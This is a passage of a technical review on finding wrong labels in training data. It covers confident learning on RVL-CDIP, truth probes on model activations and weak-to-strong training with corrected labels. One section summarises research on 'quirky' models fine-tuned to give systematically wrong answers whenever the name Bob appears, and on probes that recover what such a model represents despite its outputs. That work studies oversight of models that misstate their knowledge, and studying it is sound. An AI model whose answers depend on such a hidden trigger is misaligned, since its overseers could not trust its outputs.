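The full review found that 11.8% of the test labels were wrong. Checking only the labels that confident learning flagged with LayoutLMv3 would have shown that more than half of those labels were wrong, and that at least 1.3% of all the test labels were wrong. The best of the eleven classifiers would have raised that lower bound to 2.7%, less than a quarter of the rate the full review found.

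Relaxing the method's thresholds helped only a little. Flagging every page where the classifier contradicted the label found between 23.5% and 38.4% of the wrong labels. The classifiers agreed with the other 62% to 76%, which is close to the 80% in the earlier example of shared errors. The rankings were still useful for directing human effort, since 34.5–40.0% of the 4,719 most suspicious pages had wrong labels, about three times as many as in a random selection of the same size.

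Larson and Leach attribute the low recall to the kind of error in RVL-CDIP. Methods that judge labels with a model trained on the same labels assume that errors are rare, but here they were frequent and systematic. For example, the reviewers moved 3,878 pages out of the letter category, and 84% of them were memos. A classifier learns from the training labels to call such memos letters, and the test labels repeat the mistake. The classifier therefore gives these pages too low a memo probability to reach the memo threshold. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes this as one of two ways of missing a wrong label.

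This also explains why the most accurate classifier found the fewest errors. Accuracy here means agreement with the given labels, and LayoutLMv3 matched 94.8% of them. The review had confirmed only 88.2%, so part of LayoutLMv3's score came from reproducing wrong labels.

One recurring page reads "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE". It belongs in none of the 16 categories, but most copies are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 copies in the test data, so they agreed with 43 wrong labels. They disagreed with the other 11 labels, which were also wrong, but "advertisement" was wrong for those copies too.

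Recall also varied between categories, as this selection shows. The figures are averages over the eleven classifiers.

| Category | Wrong or unsure labels | Precision | Recall | Test pages with a near-duplicate in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 30.7% | 68.5% | 12.3% | 11.9% |
| Budget | 21.3% | 63.5% | 14.9% | 59.0% |
| Email | 11.1% | 68.9% | 5.1% | 7.0% |
| Presentation | 6.3% | 29.3% | 40.2% | 28.5% |
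| Specification | 3.4% | 37.2% | 36.0% | 82.2% |

In these categories, high precision went with low recall. Two thirds of the flagged letters had wrong labels, but the method missed 88% of the wrong labels in that category. The learned convention seems to explain the low recall better than near-duplicates do. A classifier can memorise the label of a page that it has almost seen before, but letters and emails have few near-duplicates and low recall, while specifications have the most near-duplicates and much higher recall.

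Relabelling the flagged pages with the classifier's answer would have made the dataset worse. The reviewers could assign a correct category to only 1,166 of the 4,719 pages. Confident learning flagged at most 26.1% of those 1,166 pages, and the classifier's answer was right for at most 89.0% of the ones it flagged, so relabelling would have corrected at most about 270 labels. Relabelling would also have changed about 380 labels that the reviewers had accepted, even with LayoutLMv3, which flagged the fewest pages.

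### Labels on which careful people differ

In RVL-CDIP, where the error rate was 10.5%, about half of the wrong labels were on pages that fit no category, and more than a third were on pages that fit a different category from the one given. The rest were on pages that fit two categories, including the given one. The checkers remained unsure about a further 1.0% of labels. The error rate falls to 9.0% if the pages that fit two categories count as correct, and rises to 11.5% if the uncertain labels count as errors.

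Some errors also depend on rules that Larson and Leach wrote long after the original labelling. Scanned cheques appear under both "budget" and "invoice". In the first review they made up 8.8% of the budget pages and 3.8% of the invoices, so Larson and Leach assigned them to "budget", which made every cheque labelled "invoice" an error. If the 3.8% holds throughout, cheques account for about a quarter of the errors among invoices. The original labellers may have followed a different rule, and a classifier trained on their labels could not have learned the new one. The change of definition may therefore explain part of the low recall.

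Experts who apply the same definition can still disagree. The two experts in the study by Nahum and colleagues gave the same answer in 76% of the disputed cases when they worked separately, so the verdict on about a quarter of the labels would have depended on which expert did the audit. Discussion raised their agreement to 93%. Most of the changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one expert had noticed a contradiction that the other had overlooked. The roughly 15 cases that remained unresolved may have no right answer.

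Graded labels make errors even harder to define. Nahum and colleagues also tested language models on SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries that crowd workers and experts had rated from 1 to 5 for qualities such as fluency and relevance. They treated the crowd's median rating as the label and the experts' median as the correct answer. They ignored one-point differences, because counting them would have flagged more than half of the dataset. When the models differed from the crowd by more than a point, the experts' rating was usually closer to the models', even when the models had low confidence. But any two of the three experts gave the same rating only 60% of the time, so the correct answer is also uncertain.

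In the VariErr dataset, annotators rechecked the reasons they had given for their labels. Of the 100 labels that the best training-based detector ranked as most suspicious, about 24 were errors and roughly half were valid alternatives. A reviewer who expected a single right answer might have marked many of those alternatives as errors too, so the detector's measured precision could range from 24% to about 75%, depending on the reviewer.

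Chew and colleagues used VariErr to test whether a labelling task has one true answer for each item or answers that legitimately differ between annotators. Their example of an ambiguous item is the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where "that can talk" could describe the bird or the cage. They found that all three error terms in their model, for the item, the annotator and the occasion, contributed to the labels. If a task has one true answer, a more competent reviewer can settle a dispute. If valid answers differ between people, an outside expert who rejects a label is only adding another opinion, and auditors have to ask the annotator again to find out whether the label was a slip.

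## Truth probes as a second opinion on a label

The classifiers in the RVL-CDIP audit missed most of the wrong labels because they had learned to predict those labels. A truth probe may avoid this problem because it uses a model's internal activations instead of its answer.

### Building a probe from known statements

A language model splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a few dozen layers. Each layer computes a list of several thousand numbers, the activations, for every token. Most truth probes use the last token's activations, because these can draw on the whole sentence. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, build a probe in four steps:

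1. Collect statements that people have labelled true or false, such as simple claims about cities, inventors and chemical symbols.
2. Run the model on every statement and record the last token's activations at one layer.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations.
4. Test the classifier on other statements.

The simplest classifier subtracts the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones. Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The probe's weights are the difference, (2, 0), so it doubles the first activation and ignores the second. The true average scores 6 and the false average scores 2, so a new statement counts as true if it scores above the midpoint, 4. Logistic regression, the other common choice, finds the weights that best fit the labels and converts a score *s*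 into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

The choice of layer matters, and Bao and colleagues pick the one where the true and false groups are furthest apart compared with the spread within each group. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, this was layer 12 of 32. To check that the probes weren't finding a pattern the model hadn't learned, they also fitted probes to a copy of the model with random weights. On statements about animals, those probes had an AUC (here the chance that a true statement scores higher than a false one) of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained weights.

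### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search, which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced, trains a probe without any labels. It turns each yes/no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x+) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x−), and records the activations for both. It then rescales the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. Finally it looks for a probe p that minimises this quantity, summed over all questions:

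(p(x+) − (1 − p(x−)))² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. The second term penalises a probe that avoids contradiction by giving both a probability of 0.5.

| p(x+) | p(x−) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
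| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first and last rows have the same loss, although one probe classifies "cats are mammals" as true and the other classifies it as false. The method can separate two groups of answers, but the formula doesn't identify which group is true. Someone has to test the probe on questions with known answers and reverse its outputs if it gets most of them wrong. The supervisor's labels can also show whether to reverse the probe if most of them are right, which may not be the case on a topic where the supervisor repeats one mistake.

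### Auditing a label

To check a training set, someone could proceed as follows:

1. Collect trusted statements that resemble the dataset in topic and wording, including negations, and set some of them aside.
2. Fit a probe to the strong model's activations on the rest. Use the statements set aside to check the probe's direction and to choose a threshold.
3. Write each training example as one statement per possible answer, such as "The planet with the shortest day is Mercury" and "The planet with the shortest day is Jupiter".
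4. Flag the label if the statement with another answer scores higher by more than the threshold.
5. Have an expert check the flagged labels and a random sample of the others.

After training has taught the model to answer "Mercury", its middle layers may still represent Jupiter as the correct answer, so a probe on those layers can flag the label. Before training, the supervisor's labels haven't influenced the model's own answer either, and that answer is easier to get than a probe's. A probe is then worth the extra work only if it is more accurate.

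A limited search found no study that used truth probes to clean a training set and measured how many wrong labels they caught. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) surveys and compares error detectors, but "probing" in its title refers to examining trained models in general. In related work, researchers have used probes to weight a weak model's labels. The rest of the evidence is indirect and comes mostly from comparing probes with answers.

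### Where probes and answers differ

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared truth probes with the model's output probabilities in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early open models. For each of three datasets, they trained a linear probe on examples with known answers and tested it on other examples. The table gives the accuracy for GPT-J of the probe, the model's output, and a weighted average of their probabilities.

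| Dataset | Model's answer | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The gap on CREAK is large because the model's answers were no better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably change the result. The comparison also favours the probe because only the probe was given training examples. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question–answer pairs, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ.

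Most disagreements between probe and answer arose because one of them was uncertain. Confident contradictions, in which both were confident but disagreed, were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. CREAK had more of them, but the probe was also wrong on many CREAK examples. A label check depends on confident contradictions, so probing these models would have added few useful flags to those from their answers.

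Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) later found a stronger signal by choosing the token more carefully. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, they had four language models write free-form answers and trained probes to predict which were wrong. The signal was strongest at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7b-instruct, the probe's AUC on trivia questions was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score computed from the model's outputs. On math problems it was 0.92, compared with 0.71.

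Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and kept the one that the probe scored highest. This raised accuracy on all three tasks they tested. The gains reached 30 to 40 points on some groups of trivia questions, including those that the model usually got wrong. On those questions, the activations helped to identify a correct answer that the model rarely gave.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) ran a test that more closely resembles a label check. They took 500 multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong number, such as one ten times too large. Linear probes on small open models distinguished the corrupted problems from the clean ones with an AUC above 0.98, while uncertainty measures computed from the outputs reached at most 0.70. The same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the model's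 final answer would be wrong, but a label check only needs to detect the error. However, an arithmetic slip is easier to verify than a factual claim, since the model can compute the right value from the problem.

### Probes before and after post-training

Post-training is the further training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied how post-training affects the gap between probe and answer, using six base models and their post-trained versions. One test used 748 pairs of negated statements, each with a true statement, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and a false version. The test measured sensitivity with d′, which is 0 for guessing, negative when false statements rank above true ones, and at most 4.54 on this test.

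Probes reached a d′ of 4.54 in all six base models. In the models' own answers, d′ was only 0.80 for base OLMo 2 and −0.88 for base Apertus, which means Apertus tended to rank false statements above true ones. Fine-tuning on example conversations raised the d′ of their answers to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and 4.54 for Apertus. Two other base models already answered perfectly.

The gap was much smaller on statements about diverse facts without negation. In the post-trained models, probes beat the models' answers by 0.21 to 0.47 on d′. The largest gap, for Gemma 3 4B, corresponds to an AUC of 0.91 for the probe and 0.85 for the answers. Some of the advantage may come from the probes having trained on statements of the same type. For simple factual labels, a probe on a current assistant model may therefore add only a little to the model's answers, but it may add more where the wording is awkward.

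Laubrock also tested how labels change a model's answers. He fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 conversations plus about 2,000 judgments of whether a person or an AI had written a German news text. With correct labels, d′ on new news texts reached 4.28, compared with −0.30 without the added judgments and 0.13 with random labels. In another version, the labels followed a stereotype that more formal texts are AI-written, which made half of the labels wrong. This shifted the answers toward the stereotype on textbook summaries, but not reliably on the other texts.

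Probes on the judged text changed little, which suggests that the labels mostly changed how the model turned its representation into an answer. An audit of a fitted model would need this to be true. But the model doesn't have to recall authorship as a fact, and classifiers that only counted words matched or beat the probes. The experiment therefore shows that information in the text can survive misleading labels, but it doesn't show that knowledge of facts does.

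### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran the closest controlled test of a model that has learned to repeat its supervisor's errors. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 yes/no datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice, but followed a wrong, systematic rule when it contained Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, the Bob labels marked a sum as correct only if its first digit was one too high.

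In the main experiment, Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's easy examples, the easiest quarter of the data, and tested them on Bob's hard examples, the hardest quarter. This setup imitates an audit in which people can verify easy statements and want to check difficult ones. Mallen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between two reference probes it closed. The lower reference, a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts, had an average AUC of 0.53 against the truth. The upper reference, trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts, had 0.87.

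| Probe | Training examples | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs of statement and negation | Alice, easy | 75% |
| Difference in means on the same pairs | Alice, easy | 72% |
| Logistic regression on the question alone | Alice, easy | 68% |
| Contrast-consistent search | Alice, easy | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search | All examples | 15% |

With easy and hard examples together, the best method closed 89% of the AUC gap between Alice's and Bob's contexts. Closing 75% of the gap corresponds to an AUC of about 0.79. The middle layers gave the most reliable results, which suggests that the wrong answers formed in later layers.

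The results varied a lot between datasets. On SciQ, a dataset of science questions, no method closed more than 47% of the gap. Label checks would involve similar factual questions, so the average may overstate how well the method would work for them.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's contexts without using the probe to predict the right answer. They recorded the probe's scores at every layer on Alice's easy examples and measured how far the scores on a new example departed from that pattern. This separated Bob's hard examples from Alice's hard examples with an AUC of 0.95. In a label check, this method could pick out examples that need an expert, but it would not suggest a replacement label.

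The set-up is easier than a real audit in two ways. The fine-tuning taught the models correct answers for Alice alongside the wrong ones for Bob, while a mislabelled dataset has no equivalent of Alice's examples to keep the correct answers in use. The name Bob also marks every context in which the labels are unreliable. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats the set-up with recurrent networks but keeps both features.

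### A probe trained on the supervisor's labels

A probe that is also trained on the supervisor's labels may learn to predict the supervisor's judgement instead of the truth. In the quirky models, on the final layer in Bob's contexts, a probe trained on correct labels had an AUC of 0.86 against the truth, almost as high as in Alice's contexts. A probe trained on Bob's labels had an AUC of 0.53. The activations contained the correct answer in both cases, so the difference came from the labels.

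The remedy is to train the probe on statements that don't depend on the supervisor. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple factual statements and applied them to exam questions from MMLU. These probes generally had a higher AUC than probes trained on MMLU itself. Undisputed facts may therefore be better training data for a probe than the dataset under review, even when that dataset's labels are right.

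Using trusted statements doesn't remove errors that most people share. Bao and colleagues point out that language models learn largely by imitating human text, so their probes probably capture a mixture of fact and widely accepted belief.

### An unsupervised probe that finds something else

Contrast-consistent search doesn't use the supervisor's labels, but features other than truth can minimize its loss equally well. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove this by construction in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. The probe can track any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. It gives x+ a probability of 1 and x− a probability of 0 if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value.

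The proof shows that such probes exist. It doesn't show that a linear probe can represent every property, or that training would find that probe. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added a distracting word to the end of film-review prompts, "Banana" for half of them and "Shed" for the other half, and trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The unsupervised methods then classified the reviews no better than chance. Contrast-consistent search gave mixed results over 50 random starting points, and a substantial number of its probes perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

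In a second experiment, which resembles a label check more closely, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. An audit would run the same risk if its prompts included the annotator's label or reasons. In an instruction-tuned version of T5, the effect became equally clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion emphatically.

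An auditor can avoid some of these failures by leaving opinions out of the prompts, planting a distracting feature to see whether the probe follows it, and checking the probe against trusted statements. The auditor can also train a supervised probe on trusted statements instead of using an unsupervised method. In the quirky models, supervised probes trained on easy examples did better than contrast-consistent search, which closed only 15% of the gap when its training data included Bob's contexts.

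*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) is more optimistic, reporting that methods without human labels can match or exceed human supervision on a variety of tasks, even for training a general-purpose assistant. Farquhar and colleagues, however, expect future consistency-based methods to keep confusing a model's knowledge with that of a character it simulates. High average accuracy doesn't rule out this confusion, because the character's answers are also correct on most ordinary examples.

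### Probes on unfamiliar tasks

A probe may work on the statements it was trained on and fail on the dataset under review. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most AUCs were above 0.5, but the probes rarely did better than a score computed from the model's output probabilities. They transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of trivia questions. The test was generous because it counted a probe that ranked everything in reverse as a success, and an auditor without correct answers would not know to flip the ranking.

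Laubrock trained a truth probe on simple geographic statements and applied it to negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe's ranking was reversed, with false statements above true ones (d′ of −1.28 and −1.43, respectively). The probe apparently detected whether a city and a country belong together and ignored the word "not". In the versions fine-tuned on conversations, the same test gave a d′ of +0.69 and +3.05.

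Bao and colleagues attribute truth probes' failure to transfer to new kinds of statements more to the language model than to the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, a weaker model, and succeeded on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They counted any AUC above 0.5 as success, so the successful probes tended to score true statements above false ones but may not have been accurate. Stronger models probably make transfer easier, but an auditor still needs trusted examples of each kind of statement in the dataset.

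In the same paper, Bao and colleagues applied a probe trained on simple statements to trivia answers from Llama-3.1-8B. They sampled 20 answers to each question, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. These figures give a rough estimate of how well a transferred probe would detect errors. It rejected about 20% of the answers. About 80% of the rejected answers were wrong (precision), and they made up about 35% of all the wrong answers (recall).

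If those answers had been labels, the probe's precision would have looked excellent because 45% of them were wrong. It rejected about 7% of the correct answers. At these rates, in a dataset of 10,000 labels with 500 errors, it would flag about 177 wrong labels and 666 correct ones, a precision of 21%. Raising the threshold would improve precision but lower recall. The estimate assumes that the supervisor's mistakes are as easy to detect as the model's own.

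### Facts the model has not learned

A probe can only recover information that the activations contain. If the model never learned which planet has the shortest day, a probe cannot correct a wrong label about it. Laubrock's results on diverse facts are consistent with this limit, since the probes scored well below perfect in every model and the models' own answers scored only a little lower.

Probes also struggle to detect firmly learned mistakes. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognise the trivia questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. The AUC was between 0.59 and 0.67, compared with 0.81 to 0.88 for questions that the model consistently got right. A model is most likely to disagree strongly with a correct label when it makes the same mistake repeatedly, so a probe helps least where the model's answer is most misleading.

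Mallen and colleagues reply that a probe can be useful without being more accurate than the supervisor or the model's answer, as long as it makes different mistakes. Results from Liu and colleagues support this slightly. Averaging the probe with the model's answer beat the probe alone in four of six cases, but by less than two points. For checking labels, it matters more that the probe's mistakes differ from the supervisor's than from those in the model's answers. They are likely to differ from the supervisor's when the supervisor misread a question, and less likely to when the supervisor and model learned the same misconception or somebody implanted a false belief in the model.

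## Training a strong model on corrected weak labels

Finding wrong labels helps training only if a model learns more from the corrected labels than from the original ones. Weak-to-strong experiments test this by training a strong student on a weaker teacher's labels, with and without some correction, and measuring the student's accuracy against known correct answers.

### Performance gap recovered

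Most of these experiments report the performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced. It combines three accuracies on the same test set: the teacher's, the student's when trained on the teacher's labels, and the student's when trained on correct labels instead (the ceiling).

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher's accuracy is 83.8%, the student's is 88.1% and the ceiling is 93.4%, the PGR is 4.3 / 9.6, or 45%. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher, 100% if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its teacher.

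With yes/no labels, a positive PGR means only that the student is right in more than half of its disagreements with the teacher. If the student in the example disagreed with its teacher on 20% of the test questions, it was right on 61% of those. If it disagreed on only 6%, it was right on 86%. Both cases give the same PGR, so PGR alone doesn't show whether a student's disagreement is good evidence against a label or little better than chance.

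### The auxiliary confidence loss

The early remedy for bad weak labels left every label in place and weakened its pull wherever the student disagreed. Burns and colleagues call it an auxiliary confidence loss:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student's prediction, teacher's label) + α × CE(student's prediction, student's own answer)

CE is cross-entropy. The student's own answer is its current prediction rounded to yes or no, and α is the weight on that answer. The formula is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the teacher's label and the student's rounded answer. Suppose the student gives the true statement "Jupiter has the shortest day of any planet" a probability of 0.9, and the teacher gives it 0.2. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 0.2. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so the student moves only slightly and still answers "true". If the student were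 wrong and the teacher right, the target would be the same, and the student would keep its mistake.

Two details limit this risk. Training starts with α at 0 and raises it over the first fifth of the run, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so the student learns the task from the teacher before its own answers count. The cut-off for rounding the student's probabilities is also set separately for each batch, rather than fixed at 0.5, so that half the examples count as "true" and half as "false", because the datasets contained equal numbers of each. Like the class thresholds in confident learning, this stops a student that leans towards one answer from reinforcing that bias. It made little difference for most datasets but helped a lot in a few. It also requires knowing the class balance, and Burns and colleagues consider it practical only when there are few classes.

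They fine-tuned models of the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, on three kinds of task.

| Task | PGR from plain fine-tuning on weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, as yes/no questions | Over 20% even for very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | The confidence loss, from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and largest student |
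| Chess puzzles | Near 0 for the weakest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training through models of intermediate size, each teaching the next |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the text of the conversations, which added 10–20 points |

The nearly 80% figure is a median for the widest gap between teacher and student. When the gap was small, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. It also helped little, or hurt performance, on datasets where larger models scored worse even with correct labels. Burns and colleagues found no method that worked in every setting and described theirs as proofs of concept.

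Later tests with other models found smaller gains. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) tested the loss on GPT-2-series models with a harmlessness dataset and reported only a slight improvement, though with α set to 0.2. In the comparison by Lang, Huang and Li described below, the loss lowered PGR on one dataset from 4% to −11%, leaving the student worse than its teacher.

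### Which supervisor errors students copy

The confidence loss was meant to stop students from copying their teacher's mistakes. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would reproduce the teacher and have a PGR of 0. Training in the experiments stopped long before that point, but students paired with much weaker teachers often improved at first and then got worse within a single pass over the data. On the language tasks, stopping each run at its best point, judged by correct labels, raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end. This is impractical because it requires the correct labels, but it shows how much copying reduced performance. The confidence loss reduced students' agreement with their teachers, mainly on examples the teachers got wrong.

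Burns and colleagues also compared label errors that a student can predict with random errors, which it can't predict. They took one model's activations on a dataset of science questions and trained weak classifiers on only part of these activations, so that a student using all of them could reproduce its teacher exactly. Students barely improved on these teachers. When Burns and colleagues instead made the labels equally inaccurate by flipping correct ones at random, students became much more accurate than the labels.

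A more extreme test added to every question a sentence that stated the teacher's verdict, so a student could imitate the teacher just by reading the prompt. The average PGR fell from about 20% on the original questions to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The 4.6% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the true value could well be zero.

Students therefore copy most readily the same systematic errors that detectors tend to miss. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be better at imitating people than today's models are at imitating smaller ones. If so, weak-to-strong results with small models as teachers overstate how well strong models will generalize from human supervision.

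### Keeping the student's answer where it knows

The confidence loss treats the student's answers alike, whether it knows the subject or not. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replace a weak label only when a classifier judges that the student knows the answer. The method has four steps:

1. The strong model answers questions from a different dataset whose correct answers are available, such as the school science questions of ARC. Each question gets the mark "I know" if the answer was right and "I don't know" if it was wrong.
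2. The researchers fine-tune the strong model to predict these marks. They call the predicted probability P(IK), for "I know".
3. On the weakly labelled dataset, questions with a P(IK) above 0.8 get the strong model's own answer. The others keep the teacher's label.
4. The remaining weak labels move slightly towards the labels of similar examples in the same batch. The new label is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the average of the others, with more weight on examples whose internal representations are close.

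The last step can reverse a label only if the teacher was nearly undecided. A weak label of 0.44 or lower stays below 0.5 even if every similar example is labelled 1. Almost all the reversals must therefore come from the student's own answers.

Whether a threshold of 0.8 is high enough depends on the teacher's accuracy. The following estimates assume that P(IK) is an accurate probability and that the student's errors are independent of the teacher's. A GPT-2 teacher in these experiments was right on 65% of science questions, so when a student with a P(IK) of 0.8 disagrees with it, the label is wrong about 69% of the time. Qwen-1.8B, a better teacher, was right on 84%, so the same disagreement would mean a wrong label only 44% of the time. With the better teacher, replacing labels near the threshold introduces more errors than it fixes, although the student's P(IK) will be much higher for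 many of the replaced labels.

The student in all the experiments was Qwen-14B, an open model from Alibaba. BoolQ contains yes/no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA tests reading comprehension that requires common sense. The last three columns give the PGR.

| Teacher | Dataset | Teacher's accuracy | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ (science) | 64.7% | 46% | 61% | 65% |
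| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9% | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2% | 21% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ (science) | 83.8% | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9% | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1% | 21% | 21% | 45% |

Selective training came first in all six comparisons, including those with four other modified losses, but sometimes by only a small margin. On BoolQ with the Qwen teacher, it reached 83.39% accuracy, compared with 83.33% for a competing loss.

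The gains also don't all come from replacing labels. With the Qwen teacher on SciQ, the smoothing step alone raised PGR from 45% to 63%. Teaching the student to predict P(IK) without using the predictions raised it to 64%, perhaps because this gave the student extra practice on science questions with correct answers. The full method reached 71%. Replacing labels mattered more on CosmosQA, where smoothing alone left PGR at 21%, teaching the student to predict P(IK) without using the predictions raised it to 30%, and the full method raised it to 45%.

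The method depends on P(IK) being reliable on questions unlike those in its training data. Lang, Huang and Li measured this with the AUC, here the chance that a question the student gets right has a higher P(IK) than one it gets wrong. A classifier trained on ARC had an AUC of 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.8 on BoolQ and CosmosQA. Its AUC was 0.64 on WinoGrande, a harder commonsense test, and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Even a classifier trained on GSM8K reached only 0.69. Lang, Huang and Li describe the transfer as promising, but a supervisor most needs help with hard, unfamiliar questions, where the student's P(IK) is the least reliable guide to whether its answer is right.

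### Scoring each label from the teacher's activations

The teacher's activations can also give evidence about its labels. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small neural network to estimate the probability that a weak label is correct, which the paper calls a trust score. The network's input is the teacher's last-layer activations at the final token of its answer. The network is a kind of truth probe on the weak model instead of the strong one, so the disagreement is between what the teacher wrote and what its activations suggest.

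A network that takes the teacher's activations as input is trained on a source dataset with correct answers, where each of the teacher's answers can be marked as right or wrong. The network then scores the teacher's labels on the target dataset, and the student is trained on the labels with the highest scores. This adds little computation, because producing the labels already requires computing the teacher's activations.

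For general knowledge, the source was MMLU and the targets were five other multiple-choice question sets. The trust scores there had an AUC of 0.92, and 98% of the kept labels were correct. For mathematics, the source was a set of standard problems and the target was a harder set of competition problems, on which 69% of the kept labels were correct. For chess, the source and target came from the same collection of puzzles, and 95% of the kept labels were correct, although the teacher solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles.

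The table gives test accuracy in per cent. "Random weak labels" means as many weak labels as the filter kept, chosen at random. "Correct labels" means the same number of examples with the right answers.

| Task and student | Teacher | Untrained student | Random weak labels | Trust-filtered labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
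| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 4.3 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

On general knowledge, students trained on filtered weak labels did about as well as those trained on correct labels. The difference was not statistically significant in five of eight combinations of teacher and student, and the filtered labels were better in a sixth. On chess, filtered labels were better in four of eight combinations, all with Qwen students, but the larger OLMo2 students did far worse with them than with correct labels.

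Uzunoğlu and colleagues report "recovery", which is like PGR but measured from the untrained student's performance instead of the teacher's. For OLMo2-13B on general knowledge, recovery is 12% with random weak labels and 96% with filtered ones. The untrained student already has a PGR of 81%, which rises to 83% with random weak labels and 99% with filtered ones. A high PGR can therefore mostly reflect what the student knew beforehand, so recovery is the better measure of what the labels contributed.

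In the chess results for Qwen3-14B, a teacher that solves 7% of the puzzles produces a student that solves 38%, almost as many as a student trained on correct labels. The untrained student solves none, probably because of the way the test was set up, and even mostly wrong labels probably teach it how to answer.

Filtered weak labels can beat correct ones because the filter also changes which examples the student sees. The filter's scores favoured easier puzzles, judging by their ratings. Training on random weak labels with the same mix of difficulties recovered part of the gain for the smaller students but none for the two largest. When the researchers kept the filtered puzzles and replaced the few wrong labels with the official answers, Qwen3-14B scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the teacher's moves. It scored only 39.9% when trained on randomly chosen puzzles with official answers,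 so most of the advantage over correct labels came from the choice of puzzles. The gains that Pleiss and colleagues got from cleaning image datasets may also have come partly from which images were kept.

Some labels counted as wrong were good moves. Of the moves that the filter kept but the dataset marked as incorrect, 66% led to a winning checkmate, and a chess engine often rated the teacher's move above the official one.

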